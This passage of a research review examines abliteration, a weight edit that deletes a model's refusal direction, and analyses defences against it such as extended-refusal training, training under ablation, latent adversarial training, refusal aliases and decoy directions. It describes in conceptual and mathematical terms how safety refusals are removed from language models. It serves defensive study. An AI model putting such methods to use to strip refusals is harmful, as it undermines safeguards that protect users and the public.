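The edit can also change behavior unrelated to refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a 2026 study by Fafuła in which edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task that never led to refusals. A benchmark of knowledge or mathematics would miss this change, because the decisions before and after the edit may both be reasonable.

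### Compliance and competence

An edited model that stops refusing may still give useless answers, because the edit adds no knowledge.

In the main comparison of eight larger models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, one automatic classifier labelled 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful, and another labelled 55.8%. Depending on the classifier, then, about 25% or 44% of the non-refusals were not labelled harmful. The true share of harmless replies may be smaller, because Young stopped each reply at 512 tokens. About two thirds of the non-refusals reached that limit, so the classifiers often labelled unfinished answers. Even a reply that both classifiers labelled harmful may give instructions that don't work, because the classifiers don't test whether instructions are correct.

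The difference between agreeing to a task and succeeding at it is clearer when the outcome can be measured. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), David and Gervais found that removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Carleo and colleagues found that edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but how often they succeeded depended on the model's size.

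Nikolić and colleagues (2025) avoided having to judge harmful answers by using models aligned to refuse harmless topics. They got past the refusals with jailbreaks and checked the replies for accuracy, which fell by up to 92%. That figure is for jailbreaks rather than the rank-one edit, which usually has a far smaller effect on ordinary benchmarks. But those benchmarks consist of questions that the original model would have answered anyway. To measure how the edit affects accuracy on questions the model used to refuse, researchers could apply it to a model trained to refuse mathematics and compare its answers with those from before that training.

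## Why do models trained on longer refusals resist the edit?

Ordinary refusals are short and tend to open with the same few words. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that this uniformity lets a single-direction edit remove them. They fine-tuned three chat models to give longer refusals. After the weight edit, over 90% of these models' replies to harmful questions still counted as refusals, compared with about 21% or less for the ordinary versions.

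The researchers propose that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over more dimensions of the residual stream. They inferred this from how the models behave and did not measure the number of dimensions. Other explanations also fit much of the evidence.

### What the models learned to write

An extended refusal begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines the request, then gives an ethical reason. When a user asks how to spoof email addresses for phishing, a model trained on such refusals first explains what email spoofing is, then apologises and declines, and finally describes the harm that phishing does.

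Abu Shairah and colleagues collected 4,289 harmful prompts from four public datasets and had GPT-4o write an extended refusal to each, averaging 111 words. They added 5,711 harmless instructions with helpful answers so that the models would keep answering such requests. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and the 3B and 1.5B versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct on the combined 10,000 examples.

To attack each model, they estimated candidate directions from the last tokens of the prompt, much as Arditi and colleagues did. For the fine-tuned models, they did this after the new training. They then kept the direction whose removal lowered refusals most while leaving at least 70% of the replies coherent. The test is fairly demanding because the reported score is the lowest that any acceptable candidate produced. But they estimated no candidates from the reply.

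The edit may have been incomplete. The paper defines it for a square output matrix in each layer, which fits the output matrix of an attention block but not that of an MLP, and it doesn't mention the embedding. An incomplete edit alone can't explain the results, since the same edit removed most refusals from the ordinary models. But it could contribute if training on longer refusals made the MLPs write more of the refusal signal.

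### Results and costs

The test used 550 harmful questions covering many kinds of harm. The table gives refusal, coherence and MMLU as percentages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, measured on 1,000 passages of web text. Lower perplexity is better. All six models were fully coherent before the edit.

| Model and training | Refusal before | Refusal after | Coherence after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
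|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 46.8 | 14.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, extended | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 16.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, ordinary | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, extended | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, ordinary | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
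| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, extended | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 | 54.4 | 26.7 | 49.5 |

The edit lowered the refusal score by 78 to 80 points in the ordinary models and by 3 to 9 points in the extended-refusal models.

The edit also did more damage to two of the extended-refusal models. Llama's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and about one reply in nine was no longer coherent. The 1.5B Qwen's perplexity rose from 26.7 to 49.5, while the ordinary version's rose by only 0.6.

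Abu Shairah and colleagues think this damage is a sign that refusal has become intertwined with the model's general abilities. But the edit didn't always damage the extended-refusal models more. In the 3B Qwen, it lowered the ordinary model's MMLU score by 1.6 points and the extended-refusal model's by only 0.5. Llama's perplexity also rose more in the ordinary version than in the extended-refusal one.

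The way the researchers chose the direction could also cause this damage. In an ordinary model, the search finds a candidate that removes refusals with little other effect. If no candidate does this in an extended-refusal model, the search may pick one that lowers the refusal score a little by disrupting the model a lot. The researchers found that the candidates that lowered refusal most in these models also worsened MMLU scores and perplexity most. This would happen if refusal shared its directions with other abilities, but also if the right direction was never among the candidates.

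Even before any edit, the fine-tuning lowered MMLU by 0.6 to 1.3 points and raised perplexity by 2.1 to 2.6. It also changed the length of answers to harmless instructions. The 3B Qwen's average answer grew from 236 to 439 words, while Llama's shrank from 183 to 93. Abu Shairah and colleagues could not tell whether the extended refusals, the harmless examples or fine-tuning in general had caused this.

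### Does the distance between averages show that refusal has spread?

The most direct evidence offered for spreading comes from activations. Abu Shairah and colleagues averaged the final hidden states for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then measured the distance between the two averages. The edit reduced this distance by 37.8% in the ordinary 1.5B Qwen, from 76.25 to 47.46, but by only 13.4% in the extended-refusal version, from 75.02 to 64.98. The reduction was also smaller in the extended-refusal versions of the other models, at 9.6% compared with 33.6% for the 3B Qwen and 18.3% compared with 25.6% for Llama.

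But the difference between two averages is a single vector, however many directions the model uses to refuse, so its length can't show how many there are. A simple calculation shows what the percentages might mean instead. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the averages. If the edit did nothing except delete the component of $\delta$ along $\hat{r}$, the share of the distance left would be

$$\frac{\|\delta - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top\delta\|}{\|\delta\|} = \sqrt{1 - \cos^2(\delta, \hat{r})}$$

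The ordinary 1.5B model kept 62.2% of its distance, and the extended-refusal version kept 86.6%. These percentages give cosines of 0.78 and 0.50 between the deleted direction and the final difference, but the cosines are rough because the edit also changes what later layers compute. They suggest that the deleted direction matched the final difference less well in the extended-refusal model, possibly because refusal had spread over several directions or because the search had picked a poor one.

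A larger distance also doesn't correspond to more refusals across models. After the edit, the two averages were 60.99 apart in the extended-refusal Llama and 83.28 apart in the ordinary one, yet the extended-refusal model had a much higher refusal score (92.7% versus 20.7%). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the preserved separation explains the preserved refusals.

Having activations that vary in more dimensions wouldn't guarantee resistance to the edit, because the decision to refuse can still depend mostly on one of them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* estimates the number of effective dimensions at the token just before the reply, where the paper locates that decision. The estimates were 14.7 for OLMo, 10.2 for Llama and 8.6 for Qwen. Removing one direction still eliminated refusals in the OLMo and Qwen models, as described earlier.

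### Is it just the extra safety data?

In the main comparison, the ordinary models had no further training, while the extended-refusal models were trained on 4,289 more refusals. Any extra safety training might therefore have helped them resist the edit, whatever form the refusals took.

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, has no control for this. Abu Shairah and colleagues added one for the 3B Qwen in a revision from October 2025. They trained three more copies, each on only one part of the extended refusals, and edited them the same way.

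| Part used in training | Refusal score after the edit |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 15.1 |
| Refusal only | 17.8 |
| Overview only | 81.1 |
| Ethical reason only | 86.2 |
| All three | 90.9 |

The copy trained on short refusals scored only 2.7 points higher than the ordinary model. With 550 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference could easily be noise. More refusals of the usual kind did not protect this model, which is good evidence against the extra-data explanation.

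The control covers only one model, with one training run for each version. It also doesn't match the amount of text, and a one-sentence refusal gives a model much less to learn from than a 111-word reply.

The paper also reports other benefits without comparing against a copy trained on short refusals, so some of these gains may well come from the extra safety data. After extended-refusal training, the share of successful attacks on the unedited 3B Qwen fell from 93.8% to 41.0% on one set of jailbreaks and from 53.7% to 9.3% on another. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the extended-refusal model still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the ordinary model's refusal rate fell substantially.

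### Do the edited models still refuse?

The overview-only copy was trained to describe the topic of a harmful request neutrally, and never to decline. Yet after the edit it had a "refusal score" of 81.1%. That is 66 points higher than the ordinary model's score, while the model trained on full extended refusals scored 76 points higher.

The scoring probably explains much of this resistance. The judge, another Qwen model, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Its instructions list kinds of unsafe content but don't tell it to check whether the reply declines the request. A neutral paragraph about phishing is safe by these rules, so it counts as a refusal. This matters less for the ordinary model, which usually complies when it doesn't refuse. An extended-refusal model has also learned to write a neutral overview of the topic, and it may keep doing so after it has lost the ability to refuse.

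In one published example, Abu Shairah and colleagues asked the edited 3B model for ways to steal credit card information. The model described what such information consists of and mentioned a privacy law. Then its words ran together and it printed an ever longer string of ones. The reply contains no refusal and nothing harmful.

Incoherent text can't explain most of the result. If the coherence figures come from the same replies, incoherent text accounts for at most 11 points of Llama's 92.7% and at most 4 points in either Qwen model. The larger uncertainty is how many replies were coherent overviews without a refusal, which the paper doesn't report.

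A second classifier, Llama Guard 3, gave scores of 90.4% for Llama, 94.6% for the 3B Qwen and 89.3% for the 1.5B Qwen. The paper says the two judges differ by at most 4 points, but they differ by 7.4 for the 1.5B model. Llama Guard also classifies safety, so it can't distinguish a refusal from a harmless description. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* avoids this problem by scoring refusal and harmfulness separately.

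In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained with different safety data, using a judge that labels whether each response is a refusal. Before the edit, the version whose data included unsafe passages rewritten as educational text refused more harmful prompts than any other version, but it complied with many of them afterwards. Versions that combined such text with explicit refusals, or with tags marking harmful material, lost fewer refusals. The version that combined all three changed least.

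This result appears to show that educational text alone gives little protection to refusal, as we would expect from the scoring problem, but it is only weak evidence about extended refusals. The study's edit may not have removed the refusal direction. According to the paper, the researchers subtracted each group's own average before looking for the main direction of variation, which removes the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. A model could then resist because the edit deleted something unrelated to refusal. The researchers also trained at a different stage and with different text.

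A model that answers dangerous questions with harmless overviews is still harder to misuse than one that complies. But the overviews aren't evidence that refusal has spread over more directions. The edit is supposed to remove refusal, and there's no obvious reason it should also remove a tendency to write introductions.

### Could the decision come later?

If many of the edited models' replies contain real refusals, the edit may have failed to prevent them because the researchers looked for the refusal direction too early, at the end of the prompt. An ordinary model opens its reply with a refusal, so its activations must already encode the decision to refuse by then. When a model opens with an overview, its activations need not encode that decision until it reaches the refusal sentence. At the end of the prompt, they may mostly reflect the overview it is about to write.

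Suppose that refusal depends on a single direction, $(0, 1)$, in both kinds of model. In an ordinary model, the harmful and harmless averages at the end of the prompt differ by $(0, 5)$, so the estimated direction is correct and the edit removes refusal completely. In an extended-refusal model, the difference at the same token is $(4, 3)$, because most of it comes from preparing the overview. The estimate is then $\hat{r} = (0.8, 0.6)$. Without the edit, the stream would be $(0, 5)$ when the model later reaches the refusal sentence. Deleting the component along $\hat{r}$ leaves $(-2.4, 3.2)$, so 64% of the refusal component remains and the model resists the edit, even though its refusal has only one dimension.

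The paper's measurements partly support this. Before any edit, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was smaller in the extended-refusal Llama than in the ordinary one (74.64 compared with 112.01). The same was true of the 3B Qwen (79.59 compared with 100.88). We would expect this if the models had learned to begin their replies to both kinds of prompt more similarly. But the distance hardly changed in the 1.5B Qwen, which resisted the edit best.

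An extended-refusal model can refuse even after it has begun to reply. In another example, the researchers told both versions of the 3B model to start the answer with an enthusiastic, profane phrase and then explain how to hide criminal activity online. The ordinary version followed both instructions, but the extended-refusal version wrote most of the phrase and then declined.

Studies of other models differ on when the decision to refuse forms. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* places it at the last token before the reply. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) finds that it starts earlier, just after the harmful concept appears in the prompt. Replacing activations at that earlier token produced refusals at a peak rate above 0.6, compared with about 0.3 at the final token. With a wider window of tokens, the final position matched the earlier one.

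*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a case in which refusal develops as the model generates its response. In a multilingual model, adding a harmfulness direction once, at a middle layer, briefly made a refusal word more likely, but the effect disappeared by the output. Adding the direction again at every generated token restored refusals.

These studies don't settle what happens in a model trained to delay its refusal. A model with short refusals has to determine whether to refuse by the first word, so we would expect to find its decision at or before that point. An extended-refusal model presumably also represents a request as harmful while processing it. Zhao and colleagues separate harmfulness from refusal, so a model could represent the harm at the end of the prompt without yet having the signal to refuse.

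A wrong estimate of the refusal direction can alone protect a model. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) did this deliberately in *Decoy Direction Optimization* by adding a signal that distorts the difference in means while leaving the original refusal mechanism in place.

Abu Shairah and colleagues come close to the same idea in their revised abstract, where they describe the signal as distributed across token positions. Elsewhere they still describe it as spread over dimensions of the representation. These claims differ because a model could use the same direction at twenty tokens, and one edit with the right $\hat{r}$ would remove it from all of them.

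### An experiment that would decide

A better control would change when the model refuses without changing how much it writes. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same prompts and the same three-part responses, but vary the order of the parts. One copy would see the overview first, as in the published data, and another would see the refusal first. If the edit removed refusals from the refusal-first copy as easily as from a model trained on short refusals, the delay would explain why the overview-first copy resists. If both copies resisted the edit equally well, the delay couldn't be the reason.

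Researchers could also estimate the direction where the refusal begins, by averaging activations at the token just before the refusal sentence and subtracting the average at a similar point in harmless explanations. If ablating this one direction at every layer stopped the refusals, then refusal would still be concentrated in a single direction, and the published edit would have used the wrong estimate of it. If the model kept refusing until several directions were removed, the case that refusal is spread across directions would be much stronger. As a check, ablating control directions that disturb harmless text equally would have to leave the refusals intact.

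Measuring the stable rank, as Labunets did for refusals with varied openings, would help only at a token where the topic doesn't determine the wording. Overviews of phishing and explosives begin with different words, so activations at the end of the prompt could have a high stable rank simply because the topics differ. A high stable rank would be more convincing at the start of the refusal sentence, where the wording is uniform again.

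A separate test could measure when the decision to refuse occurs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* cuts a model's reasoning after each sentence, lets the model continue ten times from each cut, and scores the outcomes. The same could be done with overviews, but only for prompts that the model refuses some of the time. If it always refuses, every cut gives the same outcome, regardless of when the decision occurred.

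All of these tests would need separate counts of explicit refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies. If the edit eliminated explicit refusals and left only harmless overviews, there would be no refusals left to explain.

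## Do other defences spread refusal, hide it or move it?

Models trained on extended refusals resist the edit, but it is unclear whether their refusal has spread over more directions or the researchers estimated the wrong direction. The same question arises for other defences, which can keep a model refusing in at least three ways. A defence can spread refusal over several directions, as varied openings may do in Labunets's experiments, so that enough remain after one is removed. It can hide the refusal direction, so that the mechanism stays the same but a difference in means gives the wrong vector. Or it can move refusal to a different direction or layer, where it may be just as concentrated as before.

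Two separate edits to the defended model help to tell these cases apart. The first removes the refusal direction estimated before the defence was applied, and the second removes a new direction estimated from the defended model.

| What the defence did | After removing the old direction | After removing the new direction |
|---|---|---|
| Spread refusal | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| Hid the direction | Stops refusing | Still refuses |
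| Moved refusal to a new direction | Still refuses | Stops refusing |

A real defence can combine spreading, hiding and moving refusal. A model that resists both edits hasn't necessarily spread its refusals, because the new estimate of the refusal direction may be poor. Measuring how many directions refusal uses would help, but most studies of defences measure only resistance.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

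If a model depends on $\hat{r}$ to refuse, a developer can train it to refuse while $\hat{r}$ is removed from its activations. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) did this with three chat models in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They computed a new difference in means for each layer every four training steps. They removed it from the activations on a random share of the harmful requests and trained the model to give the same refusal. They also trained the model on harmless requests with helpful answers, without ablation.

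They also expected this to help against jailbreaks. In the same three models, four kinds of jailbreak had shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the component along that direction to its average on plain harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer under ablation. Ordinary refusal training used the same examples but never deleted the direction.

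| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

Extra safety data accounts for very little of the improvement in Llama, but about two thirds of it in Gemma. After training under ablation, Llama gave harmful answers to 7.6% of the requests even with the direction intact, so deleting it added only 2.8 percentage points.

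The replies suggest that the direction still had some influence in the retrained model. When Yu and colleagues ablated it in the original Llama, the model answered a request about identity theft with "A sneaky question!" and then gave instructions. After the same ablation, the retrained model also began playfully but then declined. Ablation seems to have changed how both replies began, but training had apparently given the retrained model another way to reach a refusal.

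These results don't directly show what the weight edit would do. The proof that the two edits match requires a single $\hat{r}$ for the whole network, but Yu and colleagues used a different direction in each layer. If each layer's weights were edited with its own direction, earlier layers could still write along a later layer's direction. Yu and colleagues also set the component to its harmless average, as the affine edit does, because setting it to zero had made the models noticeably worse in early experiments.

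Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computed one direction before training and kept it fixed. During training, they removed it from a quarter of the activations on average, choosing each layer with probability one half and then each token in a chosen layer with the same probability. In some examples, they also started the reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from there.

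After this training, removing a newly estimated direction led Llama 3 8B to give harmful answers to 0.2% of requests and Gemma 7B to 0.0%. The rates for the original models were 92.5% and 78.9%. Training on the same data without ablation left both rates at about 77%. A version of Llama 3 trained without the harmful openings also resisted the edit completely, so the protection didn't depend on learning to refuse in the middle of a reply.

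In Llama 2 7B, by contrast, removing the old direction produced no harmful answers, but removing the new one produced them 36.9% of the time. According to the table of pure cases, refusal had partly moved to another direction that a difference in means could still find. In Llama 3, the rate of harmful answers was only 0.4% after removing the old direction and 0.2% after removing the new one. This is what we would expect if refusal had spread, but it could also mean that the new direction was poorly estimated.

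In a separate comparison on Llama 3, Xie and colleagues found that the defence depended heavily on the ablation probability used in training. The rate of harmful answers under ablation was still 73.5% at a probability of 0.3, but fell to 3.3% at 0.5. At 0.3, only 9% of activations lose their component along the refusal direction, so the model can keep relying on it almost everywhere. More ablation in training also made the model wrongly refuse more harmless requests, from 20.0% with no ablation to 28.5% at a probability of 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.

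The two teams disagree about whether to recompute the direction during training. Yu and colleagues recomputed it and reduced the rate of harmful answers to 10.4% in Llama 3 8B. When Xie and colleagues tried this on the same model, the rate was 75.8%, and they found the recomputed directions unstable. The teams' training methods also differed in other ways, so recomputing may not explain the higher rate.

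Both papers argue from the trained model's resistance to ablation, not from a count of refusal directions. If training under ablation spreads refusal across more directions, the weight edit and the activation edit will still match in the trained model, because their equivalence follows from the algebra. But both will remove a direction that the model doesn't need in order to refuse.

### Latent adversarial training

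Latent adversarial training looks for a small change to a model's activations that makes bad behaviour more likely, then trains the model to behave well despite it. The change can point in any direction, so we might expect the model to stop depending on a single direction.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, measured this in Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared the ordinary chat model with two versions trained against such changes, one with changes to the embeddings and one with changes to the residual stream at the fourth layer. For each model, they paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones, took the difference in activations within each pair, and calculated how much of the variation in these differences lay along the main directions. They then ablated each model's own refusal direction.

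| Version | Share along first direction (%) | Share along second direction (%) | Refusals after ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 49.4 | 4.8 | 20.4 |
| Changes to embeddings | 43.8 | 4.8 | 38.1 |
| Changes to the residual stream | 54 | 20 | 16.9 |

If these are shares of the squared singular values, the stable rank is one divided by the first share, which gives 2.0 for the chat model, 2.3 for the embedding version and about 1.9 for the residual-stream version. Latent adversarial training made the differences slightly more concentrated by this measure. It also made the second direction four times as important, so the signal might be better described as having two strong directions instead of one, but removing a single direction still worked. The refusal rates of 16.9% and 20.4% have overlapping confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether the training helped or hurt.

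The version with changes to the embeddings had the highest stable rank and kept the most refusals, which is consistent with spreading refusal protecting a model. But its stable rank was barely higher than the chat model's, and three models are too few to establish a trend. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so some of the variation probably reflects topic and style.

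Abbas and colleagues also report that the residual-stream version resisted the removal of directions taken from the other models better than the removal of its own. This suggests that its refusal direction had moved somewhat.

Tests of latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B have given very different results. Under ablation, the trained model gave harmful answers to 45.0% of requests in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, 91.0% in those by Xie and colleagues, and 6.8% in those by Muhamed and colleagues. The 6.8% may reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than resistance to ablation, because that model also answered only 20.8% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 94.8% for the original model. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the trained model answered 98.0% of a similar set of harmless prompts, so the groups may not have tested the same version.

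### Does adversarial training move refusal?

The clearest evidence against spreading comes from *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites as a counterexample. Lan, Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to refuse harmful requests with adversarial suffixes attached, and kept updating the suffixes as the model changed. At several points they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without much effect on harmless prompts.

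| Training step | Layer of the best direction | Harmful requests with a suffix that succeeded (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 100 | 24 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 250 | 0 | 3.5 | 66.4 |
| 500 | 0 | 25.0 | 22.8 |

In this model, adversarial training moved the best refusal direction from a late layer to the first one. The effective rank, another measure of how many directions carry a signal, stayed between 1.23 and 1.27, so the training did not add dimensions.

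However, the best direction's move to the first layer doesn't explain why the model resisted the suffixes. The model resisted every suffix at steps 50 and 100, before the move, when it also refused every harmless test prompt. By the time the best direction had reached the first layer, the model was more useful and easier to attack. In a comparison model with ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, the best direction had already moved to an early layer by step 50, and the suffixes succeeded more than half the time.

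It's also doubtful that the direction in the first layer is a refusal direction in the usual sense. Its score for controlling refusal was about 0.20, against 0.97 for the earlier directions. Lan and colleagues note that late layers could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, but that directions there had become harder to use without exceeding their limit on side effects. The first layer may have been selected partly because better candidates no longer met that limit.

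Ablating the new direction had the opposite of the expected effect. At step 500, it cut the suffixes' success rate from 25.0% to 0.3%. Removing three directions from the same layer raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 22.8% to 96.8%. The affine account could explain this. If harmless prompts have a component of −8 along the direction and harmful ones −3, setting the component to zero moves every prompt past the harmful average, so the model should refuse more.

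Lan and colleagues ablated only at the selected layer and did not test the weight edit. In general, moving a concentrated signal to an earlier layer shouldn't protect it from a complete weight edit, which changes the matrices that write to the residual stream in every layer. The edit would still need the right direction, though, and a direction estimated at the old layer might no longer be the right one.

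### Safety from the start of training

All of these defences change a model that has already been pretrained. Safety pretraining instead adds safety data to the base model's training text. In a study by Agnihotri and colleagues, the model trained on the fullest mix of this data resisted editing the most. This shows only that the model resisted, not why, and the edit may have missed the refusal direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that the same study found Qwen 3, from a different developer, resistant in one of its setups.

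If the defence works, it would complicate the comparison between the edit and safety training. The base matrix $W_0$ would already contain some of what makes the model refuse, so the safety delta $D$ would no longer hold all of it. The edit deletes $PW_0$, so it would also remove part of the safety training.

### Writing refusal under an alias

The defences so far try to change how the model refuses. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to leave its behaviour unchanged and make the direction harder to find. For a single direction, the method changes each selected writer matrix to

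$$\tilde{W} = W + (a - \hat{r})\,\hat{r}^\top W = \big(W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W\big) + a\,\hat{r}^\top W$$

where $a$ is a random vector, the alias. The part in brackets is exactly the edit that removes refusal. The last term puts the same signal back in another direction, so where the original matrix wrote $3\hat{r}$, the new one writes $3a$. The whole change is still rank-one.

On its own, this would stop the model from refusing, because later layers respond to $\hat{r}$ and not to $a$. Truong therefore also changes the matrices that read the stream, using a least-squares fit on sample activations to keep their outputs as close as possible to the originals.

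The alias doesn't weaken the signal. In Llama 3 8B, its entries have a standard deviation of 0.025, which in 4,096 dimensions gives a vector of length about 1.6, compared with 1 for $\hat{r}$. If every matrix used the same alias, a new difference in means would tend to point along it, so refusal would only have moved. Rotating the whole residual stream also only moves refusal, because the difference in means rotates with it. If each matrix has its own alias, no single vector matches them all, so hiding the direction from an estimator also spreads the signal over several directions.

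Truong tested the method against weight orthogonalization, using a refusal score that the paper does not define. The score goes as low as −16, so it isn't a percentage.

| Model | Score before the edit, undefended | After the edit, undefended | After the edit, with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.03 | 5.69 | 7.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.12 | −16.01 | −1.31 |

The aliases raised the score after the edit by 2.16 points in Llama and 14.70 in Gemma. The Llama result is weak evidence because the edit may not have worked properly on that model. The undefended Llama kept more than half of its score, although Arditi and colleagues had almost eliminated that model's refusals. Gemma's gain is much larger, but its final score is still negative, and Truong accepts that the edit partly succeeded.

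Gemma also did much worse on benchmarks. Its GSM8K score fell from 56.2% to 33.6% and its MMLU score from 74.1% to 69.3%, while Llama's fell by only 1.4 and 0.35 points. Truong attributes the difference to the rank of the changes, which was four per writer matrix in Gemma and one in Llama. An automated search chose the settings partly by how well refusals survived the attack, and Truong tested only one attack, so the gains may not carry over to others. Truong measured how well refusal resisted the attack, but not how many directions it uses.

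### Decoys

Muhamed and colleagues repurpose a few MLP units that contribute little to the model to produce a decoy signal larger than the refusal signal. Each unit reads $c$, the residual stream's component along $\hat{r}$, and writes along a decoy direction perpendicular to $\hat{r}$. The amount it writes grows with the square of $c$ when $c$ is large and positive, and soon becomes very small as $c$ falls below zero. Harmful prompts therefore produce a much larger decoy signal than harmless ones.

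Suppose the difference in means is $(3, 0)$, with refusal as the first coordinate, and the decoy changes it to $(3, 30)$. The estimated direction is then about $(0.10, 0.995)$, nearly perpendicular to refusal. If a later block writes $(3, 0)$ without the decoy, deleting the estimated direction leaves $(2.97, -0.30)$, so 99% of the refusal component remains.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a general bound. For one direction, the cosine between the estimate and the refusal direction is at most

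$$\frac{\rho_R}{\sigma - \rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the decoy in the difference in means, $\rho$ the size of everything else, and $\rho_R$ the part of that remainder along refusal. In the example this gives $3/(30-3)$, or 0.11, and the true cosine is 0.10.

A small cosine doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Where the stream contains $(3, 30)$, deleting the estimated direction removes everything, including the refusal component of 3. Ablating any difference in means makes the two averages coincide where the researchers measured them. The squared response helps only a little. If two prompts have refusal components of 2 and 4 and decoys of 12 and 48, their average is again $(3, 30)$, and ablation leaves refusal components of about 0.8 and −0.8. The decoy protects refusal best where the two signals occur in different proportions, as in the later block above.

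In the experiments, too, a large perpendicular signal wasn't enough. In Llama 3 8B, random decoys lowered the rate of harmful answers under ablation from 85.1% to only 72.3%, while optimised decoys lowered it to 1.8%. The optimisation repeatedly estimated the refusal direction in the current model, ablated it and adjusted the decoys so that the output changed as little as possible. Without this step, the rate was 43.2%.

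That step makes the method partly another form of training under ablation, in which only the decoy directions can change. The decoys may mislead the estimate, but they may also help rebuild refusal after the ablation. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the units restore some signal related to refusal, although they offer this to explain resistance to adversarial suffixes.

In the affected layers of Qwen 3, Mistral 7B and Yi, the new estimate of the refusal direction had a cosine near zero with the original, which is direct evidence that the estimate goes wrong. Removing the original direction from the defended models would show whether refusal still depends on it, as it should if the decoys only hide it. The effective rank defined in the paper counts strong decoys, not the directions that refusal uses.

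Each optimisation run for the defence took about two minutes on one processor. With the defence, the rate of harmful answers under ablation was below 10% in all six main model families. In Llama 3 8B, the MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the model answered 91.6% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, down from 94.8%.

When a defence hides the direction, editing the weights and ablating the activations both remove the wrong vector, so refusal may still depend on one direction even if both fail. Several of the defences described here fail against stronger tests, including weight edits that succeed where ablating the activations had failed. This difference doesn't contradict the proof that the two edits have the same effect only when they remove the same direction completely.
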